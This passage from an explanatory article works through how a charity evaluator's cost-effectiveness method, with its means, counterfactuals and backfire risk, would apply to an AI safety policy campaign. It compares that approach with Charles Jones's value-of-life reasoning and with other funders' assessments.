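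Even an organisation with a long record can be very hard to evaluate by this method. In 2024, CEARCH estimated how much Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, raises for every dollar it spends. Tan reported that the multiplier was zero with all the important inputs at their lowest plausible values, and 100 with them at their highest. CEARCH had more than a decade of donation data, which an AI policy campaign would not have.

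The choice of average can also determine whether the campaign passes. Suppose three analysts estimate 24, 2,400 and 240,000 DALYs, and CEARCH trusts them equally. The arithmetic mean is about 81,000, or 126 times GiveWell's benchmark. The geometric mean, which Tan now prefers in cases like this, is 2,400, too low to pass.

A fuller model would also account for what would happen without the campaign. Suppose the 1% risk is spread evenly over twenty years and the government would have adopted the policy two years later anyway. The campaign is then responsible for only a tenth of the benefit, or 240 DALYs per $100,000, which makes it less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities. This adjustment could matter more for AI than for salt, where CEARCH assumes only a 1% chance each year that a country acts without a campaign.

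Counting future generations would instead raise the estimate. The arsenal model's multiplier of 6.4 would increase the original result to about 15,000 DALYs, above the bar, but applying GiveWell's charities' own multiplier to them would remove most of the advantage.

The policy itself may do harm. In the illustration, a successful campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000, which is worth 24 million DALYs, or about one day of healthy life per person worldwide. If the policy also delayed useful medicines or economic growth enough that people lost more than that, it would do more harm than good. CEARCH counted the loss of freedom from a sugary drinks tax and the loss of deterrence from nuclear disarmament, so it would presumably count delayed benefits here too.

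### If the campaign raises the risk

Tan's point about negative value applies to policy as well as careers. A campaign might provoke a backlash, or win a weak law that blocks a stronger one. In the illustration, the campaign could backfire by raising the risk as much as success would lower it. A 0.5% chance of this would halve the result to 1,200 DALYs, a 1% chance would reduce the expected benefit to zero, and a 2% chance would make the expected harm as large as the original benefit. A larger backfire could cancel the benefit at a lower probability, such as a 0.1% chance of raising the risk by a tenth.

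This also limits the use of geometric means. They work only for positive numbers, so an analyst can't use one to combine a positive estimate of a campaign's effect with a negative one. The analyst can instead average estimates of the chance of success and the chance of backfire separately, then subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit. The result may be a small difference between two very uncertain numbers.

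In 2022, a commenter raised a related problem with Tan: effects that nobody can foresee. Tan wasn't much bothered by it, provided that analysts make an honest effort to estimate what they can and expect the unknown long-term effects to be as likely good as bad. That seems reasonable for most health programmes. But critics have named particular ways in which well-meant AI work could increase the danger, and an estimate would have to put a number on each.

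### How others have approached AI work

Some organisations have evaluated AI safety programmes without estimating the value of a policy campaign. The EA Forum's *cost effectiveness analysis* page lists two studies that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in July 2023. Both concern AI safety research, one covering programmes for students and the other programmes for professionals.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has written for donors who want to act on AI more broadly. Its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* introduces a 140-page technical report and a shorter guide for philanthropists. Founders Pledge argues that technology companies are racing to build riskier systems while governments have failed to act decisively. That is a reason to look for good grants, but comparing a grant with a salt campaign would still require an estimate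 of how much risk the grant removes.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones noted that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones also noted that the US in effect gave up about 4% of its income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In a 2026 interview with Stanford GSB, Jones said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify economically large measures.

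Jones's figure of $10 million per life sets a much easier test than CEARCH's. At 30 healthy years per life, it allows about $330,000 per healthy year, roughly 2,000 times GiveWell's benchmark. Even the lowest positive result in the illustration, 24 DALYs per $100,000, works out to about $4,200 per healthy year and would pass easily. In a discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a commenter objected that $10 million per life fits poorly with the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities.

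Jones asks how much a country should be willing to pay to protect its own people, while CEARCH asks where a donor's next dollar does the most good. Both answers depend on how much risk the spending removes, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate in CEARCH's method.
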